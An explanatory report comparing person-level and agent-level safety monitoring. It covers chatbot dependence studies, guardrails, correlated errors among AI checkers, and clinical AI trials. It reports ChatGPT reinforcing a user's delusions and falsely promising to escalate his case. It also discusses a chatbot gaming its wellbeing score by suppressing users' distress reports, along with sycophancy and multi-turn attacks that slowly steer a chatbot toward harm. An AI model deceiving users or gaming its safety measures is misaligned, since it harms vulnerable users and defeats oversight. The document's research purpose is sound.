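The test identifies only the agency as a cause. That seems too simple, because the agency's £150 would have been within the limit if nobody else had taken anything.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among everyone who contributed to it. The analyst calculates it here by adding the three deductions in every possible order and noting which deduction takes the total over £200 in each.

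| Order | Running total | Crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, court, landlord | £150, £240, £300 | Court |
| Agency, landlord, court | £150, £210, £300 | Landlord |
| Court, agency, landlord | £90, £240, £300 | Agency |
| Court, landlord, agency | £90, £150, £300 | Agency |
| Landlord, agency, court | £60, £210, £300 | Agency |
| Landlord, court, agency | £60, £150, £300 | Agency |

The agency crosses the limit in four of the six orders, so its share is 67%. The court and the landlord get 17% each.

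The shares depend on what the analyst divides. If they divide the £100 excess instead of the fact that the limit was broken, the agency's average contribution is about £42, the court's £37 and the landlord's £22. The court's share more than doubles, although the facts of the case are the same. Neither calculation takes into account who was allowed to take the money. If the landlord was supposed to check the total first and didn't, most people would probably assign the landlord more than a 17% share of the blame.

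*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Shapley values to road accidents. For each moment before a crash, the method calculates how likely a crash would have been if some of the vehicles had taken the safest available action while the others did what they actually did. It assumes that every vehicle acts as safely as possible from the next moment on. It repeats the calculation for each combination of vehicles and uses the results to divide responsibility among them. Niu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of three accident scenarios from the US road safety agency.

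A driving simulator can estimate what would have happened if a car had braked, but a benefits agency has no comparable model of what Grace would have done if someone had phoned her. The number of combinations of services also grows quickly, from 8 with three services to more than a million with 20, although Niu and colleagues developed shortcuts for large groups.

### When everyone could have prevented it

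Shapley shares are least useful when the harm comes from an omission. Suppose a patient misses an urgent follow-up because nobody phoned her, although her family doctor, the hospital and the laboratory each could have done so in time. Under the counterfactual test, each could have prevented the whole harm with one call, but the Shapley value gives each a one-third share.

If ten services could have phoned, each would get only a tenth of the responsibility. The more services could have helped, the less responsible each one appears, and the same reasoning leads people to leave a problem to others. The calculation also doesn't determine which services to include. A pharmacist who happened to have the patient's number could have phoned too, but being able to phone doesn't make it her job.

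Another problem with the road-accident method is its assumption that everyone acts safely after the moment being judged. If the patient needed a call within 14 days, staying silent on day 3 would seem to carry no responsibility, because the method assumes safe action from day 4. All the blame would fall on the last day when a call could still have helped.

For omissions, it's more useful to ask who had a duty to act and whether they did. If the hospital owned the case and had to phone by day 5, the hospital missed a deadline and the family doctor and laboratory did not. If nobody had that duty, the fix is to assign it to someone before another patient misses a follow-up.

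## Tracking a person through long use of a chatbot

Long use of a single chatbot is the clearest case for person-level safety within AI, because the user deals with one AI system and the company behind it may already hold the whole history. In medicine, by contrast, responsibility for a missed phone call can be split between a hospital, a laboratory and a family doctor. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening can have hundreds of conversations, each acceptable on its own, and end up lonelier or more dependent than before.

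Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the user finds it hard to consider any other. They offer this as a scenario to investigate and don't claim that it is common. A guardrail that scores a whole conversation, like the one in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), covers more than a check of single replies, but it could miss a change that develops over many conversations.

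### Small risks over 200 sessions

Suppose each session has a 0.5% chance of causing a harmful change, such as the user giving up a friendship. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change in 200 sessions is:

`1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%`

An evaluator who tested one session with each of 200 people would expect to find one harmful change and score the chatbot at 99.5%.

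Sessions with the same person are probably not independent. In the table, the average risk stays at about 0.5% per session, but its distribution varies.

| How the risk is spread | Harmed within 20 sessions | Harmed within 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every session, for everyone | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% per session for one person in ten, zero for the rest | 6.4% | 10% |
| Rises steadily from almost zero to 1%, for everyone | 1.0% | 64% |

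If only some people are vulnerable, far fewer users come to harm, but almost all of the vulnerable ones do. If the risk grows with use, tests on new users will miss nearly all of it. The calculation also counts people who later recover and leaves out the possibility that good sessions undo the damage of bad ones.

### Simulated patients

The 0.5% is invented, and measuring the real figure would mean letting people come to harm. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients instead. The language model GPT-4o played each patient, following a profile of beliefs, symptoms and medical history. The patient filled in a standard questionnaire for depression, delusions or psychosis before and after chatting for ten rounds with a character on Character.AI, a site where users talk to fictional personas. Another AI agent changed the topic when the conversation stalled and steered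 it towards sensitive subjects.

The researchers tested four popular characters, including the Joker and a manipulative chief executive called Alex Volkov. Each character used two conversational styles, which the site calls Meow (quick and witty) and Roar (fast but more strategic). With three patients per condition and eight conversations per patient, there were 576 conversations in total.

| Condition | Score worsened, Meow | Score worsened, Roar |
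|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The paper's headline figure, deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations, is the lowest of these six averages. Across all 576 conversations, the rate was 59%. However, a rise of a single point counted as deterioration. On the depression scale, which runs from 0 to 27, clinicians treat a rise of five points as meaningful. Depression scores rose by at least that much in 10.4% of the Roar conversations, and the rate was highest for Alex Volkov, at 29.2%.

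Qiu and colleagues also built an intermediary called EmoGuard. Every three turns, one part checks for distress, another checks for distorted thinking and a third suggests how to continue. A manager program combines their findings into advice for the character, which stays in its role but softens its tone. In tests on two risky pairings of character and style, the depression scores of 9.4% and 4.2% of patients rose by five points or more without EmoGuard, and none did with it. The rates for the same pairings were 29.2% and 8.3% in the earlier experiment, so they seem to vary a lot between runs.

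With simulated patients, researchers can test a cruel chatbot character on hundreds of vulnerable "people" without hurting anyone, then change the chatbot and test again. This is a good way to find bad replies and compare characters. It can't show how many real users would get worse, because the second questionnaire records a language model's guess about how such a person would answer after the chat. There was also no comparison group that talked to a neutral character, so some of the worsening may come from discussing painful subjects. The depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, while each test lasted ten rounds. Qiu and colleagues measured the simulated patient's condition, which most chatbot tests don't, but only over one conversation at a time.

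### Planning replies around a hidden state

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, designed a program that chooses each reply according to where the user's relationship with the chatbot may be heading. They divide that relationship into five stages:

1. using the chatbot as a tool
2. attributing thoughts and feelings to it
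3. adapting one's behaviour to its apparent social role
4. an emotional attachment that extends into daily life
5. replacing human relationships with it

Only the last stage counts as harmful in their tests. The program can't observe the stage directly, so it has to infer it from the user's messages. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. A language model checks the message for four cues: attributing an inner life to the chatbot, treating it as a companion, disclosing something vulnerable, and putting it before other people.
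2. The program combines these cues with earlier ones to update the probability of each stage.
3. It considers sequences of future replies, each of which can encourage companionship, validate the user, stick to the task, challenge the user's claims or redirect the user to other people.
4. It rules out any reply that can't begin a sequence meeting the safety requirement.
5. From the rest, it picks the type of reply that leaves open the most safe and useful futures, and a language model writes the text.

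The safety requirement covers the next eight turns:

`for every user model: P(ALWAYS[0, 8 turns] NOT displaced(p)) ≥ 1 − δ`

Here `displaced` is the fifth stage and δ is the tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of reaching that stage. A user model is a set of assumptions about how strongly a person reacts to each type of reply. It is uncertain which of the program's three user models fits the person, so the requirement has to hold for all three.

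### A two-stage example by hand

Suppose there are only two stages, "attached" (safe) and "displaced" (harmful), and the program looks two replies ahead with a tolerance of 20%. Lena, an invented user, writes that she skipped a friend's birthday to keep chatting.

Suppose that of 1,000 users with Lena's history up to that message, 20 are displaced and 980 are attached. If 60% of displaced users and 14% of attached users would send such a message, it would come from 12 displaced users and about 137 attached ones. The message therefore raises the chance that Lena is already displaced from 2% to 12 in 149, or about 8%.

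A neutral reply moves a typical attached user to "displaced" 6% of the time. A warm reply that encourages companionship makes this 7.4 times as likely, or 44.4%. Both numbers come from Picano and Niyato's simulation. Assume that redirecting the user to other people divides the 6% by 7.4, giving 0.8%, and that all three chances are a quarter higher for a susceptible user. If Lena is susceptible and gets two neutral replies, her chance of staying out of the harmful stage is:

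`0.92 × 0.925 × 0.925 = 0.787, so the risk is 21.3%`

| Next two replies | Risk, typical user | Risk, susceptible user | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair with a warm reply | 49% or more | 59% or more | No |
| Neutral, neutral | 18.7% | 21.3% | No |
| Neutral, redirect | 14.2% | 15.8% | Yes |
| Redirect, neutral | 14.2% | 15.8% | Yes |
| Redirect, redirect | 9.5% | 9.9% | Yes |

Two neutral replies would be acceptable if Lena were certain to be a typical user, but she may not be. The program can still give one neutral reply now, because it could redirect her next time.

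To choose between a neutral reply and a redirection, the program gives each allowed pair a weight:

`weight = P(safe for a typical user) × e^(total usefulness)`

Picano and Niyato score the usefulness of a neutral reply at 0.60 and of a redirection at 0.25. The pair "neutral, redirect" then has a weight of 2.01. The two pairs that begin with a redirection have weights of 2.01 and 1.49, which add up to 3.50, so the program redirects Lena now. A program that chose the most useful allowed reply would have given the neutral one.

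Planning seven turns with five types of reply gives 78,125 possible sequences. Picano and Niyato therefore trained a neural network to estimate the total weight behind each first reply without listing every sequence. The network matched the exact calculation more than 90% of the time at the longer planning lengths.

### What the simulation found and assumed

They ran 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns for each method. These results are for a tolerance of 5% and plans of two replies.

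| Method | Reached the harmful stage | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly reinforcing or validating replies | 67.7% | 0.757 |
| Filter using only the latest message | 2.7% | 0.665 |
| Filter that remembers earlier messages | 3.3% | 0.675 |
| Planner | 2.7% | 0.670 |

The filter with no memory did as well as the planner, which is a problem for the claim that safety depends on a user's history. The planner did better than the filter with memory when redirecting people was less effective. A reply could then carry little immediate risk but lead to a stage from which recovery was hard. In the most extreme setting, with a tolerance of 20% and plans of seven replies, 64.0% of conversations reached the harmful stage with the memory filter and 2.2% with the planner, though the two were almost equally useful. At a tolerance of 2%, the figures were 2.5% and 0.2%.

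All of this depends on how the simulated users behave. No published study gives the 6% chance of escalation, so Picano and Niyato chose it themselves. They took the factor of 7.4 from research on conversations with frequent sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. The program learned to recognize each stage from 1,500 messages written by a language model. Picano and Niyato checked the cue detection on 177 real messages, but other language models supplied the reference answers.

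The timescale is also doubtful, because a simulated user can go from treating the chatbot as a tool to giving up on people within 30 messages, which would probably take months in real life. The method assumes that the same type of reply is safest for every user at every stage. Telling a teenager to turn to other people may be bad advice if their family is the problem.

The 5% tolerance applies to each stretch of eight turns. If every stretch used all of it, the risk over 200 turns could reach 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The simulated risk was much lower, but a limit meant to protect someone for years would have to include the risk that person has already faced. Picano and Niyato write that the method still needs validation on data from real users over time.

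### Weeks and months with real people

Several studies have followed real users, and their results are much less dramatic than the simulations.

| Study | People | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friendly against cold versions of a chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Types of chatbot and conversation |
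| Replika trial | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot against word games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 | About 12 months | None, a survey of existing users |

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open language model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a friendship. British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

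In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they liked the chatbot less over time but wanted it more. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and it also appeared among people who used the cold versions.

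The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, apparently because the political group had improved.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. Friendly versions made people more eager to seek AI companionship after a month of use, but a single conversation had no such effect, so a test of single sessions would have missed this change.

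In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used a neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, yet participants felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. In Kirk's trial, giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most outcomes. A person's reactions can build up even when the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, so resetting its memory would not remove the risk.

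Other trials found little average harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect from the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. The Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared a popular companion chatbot with word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

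The year-long studies separate cause from effect less well. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Through this path, use one standard deviation heavier corresponded to well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The study measured time with other people only at the second survey, so lower well-being may have led people to withdraw. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study of more than 2,000 adults, chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who scored as less connected on the broader measure went on to use chatbots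 more.

These averages make it unlikely that chatbots badly harm most users within a month, but they are weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If friendly chatbots lowered the emotional health of one person in ten by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of the range that Kirk's trial couldn't rule out. A person-level monitor is meant to find that one person in ten, but the trials don't yet show whether such people are that common or how to recognise them.

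### What OpenAI does across conversations

OpenAI's earlier published safeguards mostly concerned individual responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesired responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks that included emotional reliance, but these also scored what the model wrote.

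OpenAI has since begun to carry some information between conversations. Its *Our commitment to community safety* says that a harmless-looking message can be part of a more worrying pattern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. This collects less data than a full psychological profile would, and it respects some of the limits that any record kept across conversations needs.

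In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. They cover only these acute dangers, not growing dependence or isolation. The tests measured whether the reply was safe and did not check whether the person was better off a month later.

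In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which can remind users to take breaks and alert a linked parent to serious danger. Testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parent account received an alert. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers infer that the system relies on accumulated history instead of the severity of what a teenager says.

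If they are right, the system has the opposite weakness to a check on single messages. A monitor needs both triggers:

`ALWAYS ∀p: (explicit_danger(p) OR worsening_pattern(p)) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 1 hour] alert(p)`

The one-hour limit is invented. The first condition needs only one message and the second needs the person's history.

Sometimes single messages contain clear warning signs, but no one acts on them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. Even a simple count of flags per user would probably have identified Brooks. When he finally asked ChatGPT to report the problem, it said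 it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which Adler describes as a false promise.

### Misreading a person's mind

A chatbot has only typed text to go on, and someone who calls it her best friend may be joking, writing fiction or describing a real attachment. In Picano and Niyato's main test, the planner's best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns, even though the simulated users followed the planner's own model of how relationships develop. The planner still avoided most harm because it weighed every possible stage, and a company that labelled users by the most likely stage alone would do much worse.

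Even a small error rate would affect many people. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand each week would mislabel about a million people. If the system stored those labels, the mistakes could affect later conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu warn against treating automated labels as diagnoses. When a pattern is worrying, it is usually better to ask the person about it and let her see and correct any note the system keeps.

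Even with an accurate reading, an observer may mistake heavy chatbot use for the cause of a person's loneliness when it is the result. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and cutting someone off could then remove the little she has.

### Paternalism

Adults are generally free to choose their friends, even bad ones, and many people like the chatbots that researchers worry about. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that replaced it with a more challenging version would be going against what most participants wanted.

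Too much protection also makes a chatbot less useful. In Picano and Niyato's simulation, always choosing the safest plan prevented all observed harm but lowered usefulness to about 0.25 in the main test, because the chatbot kept telling everyone to talk to someone else. Many users would presumably leave for a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

A choice made after a short conversation is weak evidence of what someone wants in the long run. In Kirk's trial, the appeal of the friendly versions faded while attachment grew. But 45.2% of participants came to both like and want their chatbot more, and there is no obvious reason to interfere with them.

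The objection is strongest against restrictions that users haven't agreed to and can't see, and much weaker when the user sets the goal. For example, a user could ask the chatbot to tell her when she has gone two weeks without mentioning a plan to see anyone, and could switch this off later. Telling her about a pattern also restricts her less than limiting her use. Children and people in immediate danger may need firmer protection, but a company should have stronger evidence of harm before it imposes that protection on everyone.

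### Managing feelings to pass the test

A chatbot can influence the same feelings that its safety test measures. If developers train it to keep a user's distress score low, it might learn to help her, or it might learn to change the subject whenever she mentions being unhappy. If the test counts how often she says she is attached to the chatbot, it could discourage her from saying so without making her any less attached. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever lowers the score.

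Kirk's trial shows how easily a test could reward the wrong thing. Friendly versions improved people's mood more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but the benefit faded over the month, and people's emotional health was no better at the end. A company that measured mood after each chat would have chosen the friendly versions. EmoGuard carries a similar risk because its developers improved it using feedback from the same simulated patients they tested it on.

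Picano and Niyato's planner is also meant to steer the user's feelings, although it is designed to reduce dependence. The same program with a different target could keep people chatting for longer. Users should therefore know what the chatbot is designed to change about them, and outsiders should be able to check.

Researchers should run the test outside the chatbot and keep the answers out of its training data. They could ask a random sample of consenting users about their friendships, sleep and mood several weeks later. They would also need to contact people who had stopped using the chatbot, since the chat logs don't show whether someone left because she felt better or left in despair.

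## Testing whether person-level checks find harm that agent-level checks miss

A fair test would run person-level and agent-level checks on the same people's histories before anyone knew who had been harmed, because with hindsight it is easy to write a rule that would have caught the Medicaid error or the unlawful Australian cancellations.

### A fair comparison

A team could run the test on past records:

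1. Draw a random sample of people the service dealt with last year and join their records.
2. Fix the rules and thresholds of both kinds of check, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
3. Run the agent-level checks on each system's outputs and the person-level checks on each person's history.
4. Mix the people flagged by either check with a random sample of people flagged by neither.
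5. Have two reviewers, who don't know which check fired, read each history and decide whether the person came to harm.
6. Count the harms that each check found alone and the harms that both found.

Reviewers should not know whether the person-level monitor fired, because they might search a flagged history harder and find more in it. They also need a definition of harm that doesn't repeat the monitor's rule. If "harm" means waiting more than 14 days for an appointment, a monitor that flags such waits is right by definition. Reviewers should instead look for a consequence, such as an illness that got worse during the wait, and use evidence that neither the person-level nor the agent-level check had, such as a phone call to the patient.

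Both checks should also get the same amount of reviewers' time, because a check that flags everybody will find every harm. If reviewers can read 300 histories per check, the team should compare the harms they find in each check's 300 most urgent alerts.

Past records understate how much harm agent-level checks prevent. If a dose check blocked 40 dangerous orders last year, those orders hurt nobody, so they don't appear in the records as harm. The team should count the blocked orders separately.

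### Estimating what both checks missed

Suppose the agent-level checks find 60 harms, the person-level checks find 90, and 30 of these are the same.

| | Found by person-level checks | Missed by person-level checks |
|---|---|---|
| Found by agent-level checks | 30 | 30 |
| Missed by agent-level checks | 60 | Unknown |

Together the checks found 60 + 90 − 30 = 120 harms. The person-level checks alone found 60 of these, the agent-level checks alone found 30, and both found the remaining 30.

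The unknown number can be estimated by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, return them to the lake, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here, the person-level checks found 30 of the 60 harms that the agent-level checks had found, or half. If they find half of all harms, then 90 is half the total:

`60 × 90 / 30 = 180`

On this estimate, both kinds of check missed 180 − 120 = 60 harms.

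The estimate assumes that the two kinds of check miss harms independently, but some people are hard for both to find. If a homeless patient's records are scattered under three misspelt names, the agent-level checks may never receive his case and the person-level monitor can't assemble his history. When the checks tend to miss the same people, the estimate is too low. It can also be too high. If the agent-level checks mostly find bad outputs and the person-level checks mostly find failures to act, they will find few of the same harms, even if together they find nearly all of them.

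A formula from research on AI checkers shows how much this matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two AI models accept the same false claim. The same formula gives the share of harms that two checks both miss:

`m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))`

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of harms that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. If the checks miss 10% and 5% of harms, both miss the same 0.5% when their misses are independent, and at most 5% when the first check misses every harm that the second misses.

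Every row of this table fits the counts in the example exactly.

| Correlation between misses | Harms in total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 150 | 30 |
| 0 | 180 | 60 |
| 0.25 | about 345 | about 225 |
| 0.33 | about 600 | about 480 |

The team can't tell from the counts which row is true. A correlation of 0.25 is also realistic for AI checkers, since Gorbett and colleagues measured that average between the written answers of two models judging the same false claims. Two checks that read different records might have a much lower correlation.

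The sample of unflagged people provides better evidence. Suppose the team studies 10,000 people and the checks flag 400, including false alarms. Reviewers who read 500 of the other 9,600 histories should find about 3 harms if the checks missed 60, about 12 if the checks missed 225, and 25 if the checks missed 480. These counts are small enough to vary by chance, so if the reviewers find three harms, the number missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 170. Only a phone call or visit would uncover a harm that left no trace in any record.

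### People whom every system fails

No study described here runs this full comparison, but several measure how often AI systems fail the same people or the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters with an example. Three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates, so each has a 20% error rate whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers, but if each rejects a different two, every candidate still gets an offer.

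"Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes" analyses an audit of commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. For each of eleven datasets, it builds a "failure matrix" with a row for every case and a column for each of three systems. A developer who tests one system sees only that system's column, while a full row shows whether any system worked for that case, which makes the matrix a simple person-level record.

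On one set of face photographs, the three systems were wrong 28%, 34% and 39% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 3.8% of the photographs, but they were all wrong on 15.2%. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Improving one system often corrected few of the cases that every system got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. Over one year, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors on one dataset and its accuracy score rose, but none of those corrections helped anyone whom both of its competitors had also failed.

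Toups and colleagues report that people had no difficulty labelling the examples they looked at. This is their reply to the objection that some photographs are harder than others, so any set of systems would fail on them together. However, their data consist of test files, and the three systems all did the same job. A patient usually encounters systems that do different jobs, such as booking an appointment and reading a scan, and nobody has shown that the failures of such systems overlap as much.

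Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

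They also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it, so the 20% isn't a count of errors. But a firm that checked only its own rankings couldn't tell whether an applicant it rejected had been rejected everywhere.

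The problem can grow with the number of systems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail. A team with five checks therefore can't work out from pairwise comparisons how many people all five miss.

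### AI reviewers are not independent

A team might use language models as reviewers to save money, but this could hide the harms the test is meant to find. If the checks and the reviewers rely on similar models, they could all miss the same harms, which then wouldn't appear in the results.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was worth only about two independent votes. Even when it was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

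A majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their internal activity as well as their written answers. With one method of reading the activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a pair still accepted the same 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family.

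They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A team could ask two AI reviewers to judge "The clinic phoned Priya before day 14" and, separately, "The clinic did not phone Priya before day 14". One of these must be false, so if both reviewers accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the test misses cases where both reviewers accept the false statement and reject the true one. Those answers look the same as correct agreement.

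Human reviewers share mistakes too. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with AI models on photographs of skin disease, the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about the same photograph. The safest approach is to give some reviewers evidence that the others don't have, such as what the patient says on the phone.

### When length gives the answer away

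*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* compares checks at two levels, although both concern conversations rather than people's lives. Its main dataset has 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user messages. In half of them, a user gradually leads the chatbot towards something harmful. The other half are harmless and cover similar topics.

The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.50. The last column shows the scores from repeating the test after a language model reworded the templates that generate the conversations.

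| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Highest topic-change rating of any single turn | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Fixed formula combining three signals from the conversation | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small model trained on whole conversations | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Same model, trained to ignore the type of threat | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the whole conversation can help a lot, but the fixed formula did little better than guessing. The comparison with single turns is also imperfect, because the topic-change rating measures how far a turn has moved from the start of the conversation, which a filter that reads only the latest message couldn't measure.

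The trained model was unreliable on new kinds of harm. One type of harmful conversation involves piecing together private facts about someone. When the researchers left this type out of the training data, the model scored 0.00 on it because it rated every harmful conversation below every harmless one. The harmless versions asked about famous people such as Marie Curie and mentioned more names and places, which distorted the system's count of sensitive details. A person-level monitor tuned to detect missed appointments could fail just as badly on wrongly stopped payments.

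The most useful warning is that a program can get a perfect score on CoSafe, an older dataset of 1,800 conversations, by counting user messages without reading them. Every harmful conversation in the dataset has three user messages, and every harmless conversation has only one.

Histories of real people could have the same problem. Seriously ill patients have more appointments and prescriptions, and so more chances for something to go wrong. If the harmed patients in a test average 40 contacts and the others average 10, a monitor could do very well by flagging anyone with a long file. The team should therefore compare people with similar numbers of contacts over similar periods, and include a simple program that only counts contacts. If the person-level monitor can't beat that program, its rules about timing and totals add nothing. The count may still be useful in practice, since people with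 many contacts may be at greater risk, but the simple program would then be enough.

### Fewer clinical errors, similar patient outcomes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult on both the quality of each visit and what happened to patients afterwards. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to read it before continuing.

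*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Better notes may also have made some of the care look better than it was.

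*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors then judged each reported problem without knowing whether the clinician had used AI, much as the reviewers in the proposed comparison would.

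A treatment counted as failed if, for instance, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

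Several factors may explain why better visits didn't clearly produce better outcomes. Very few treatments failed in either group, and many patients with minor infections would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 reviewed cases with red alerts, although experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

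The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000.

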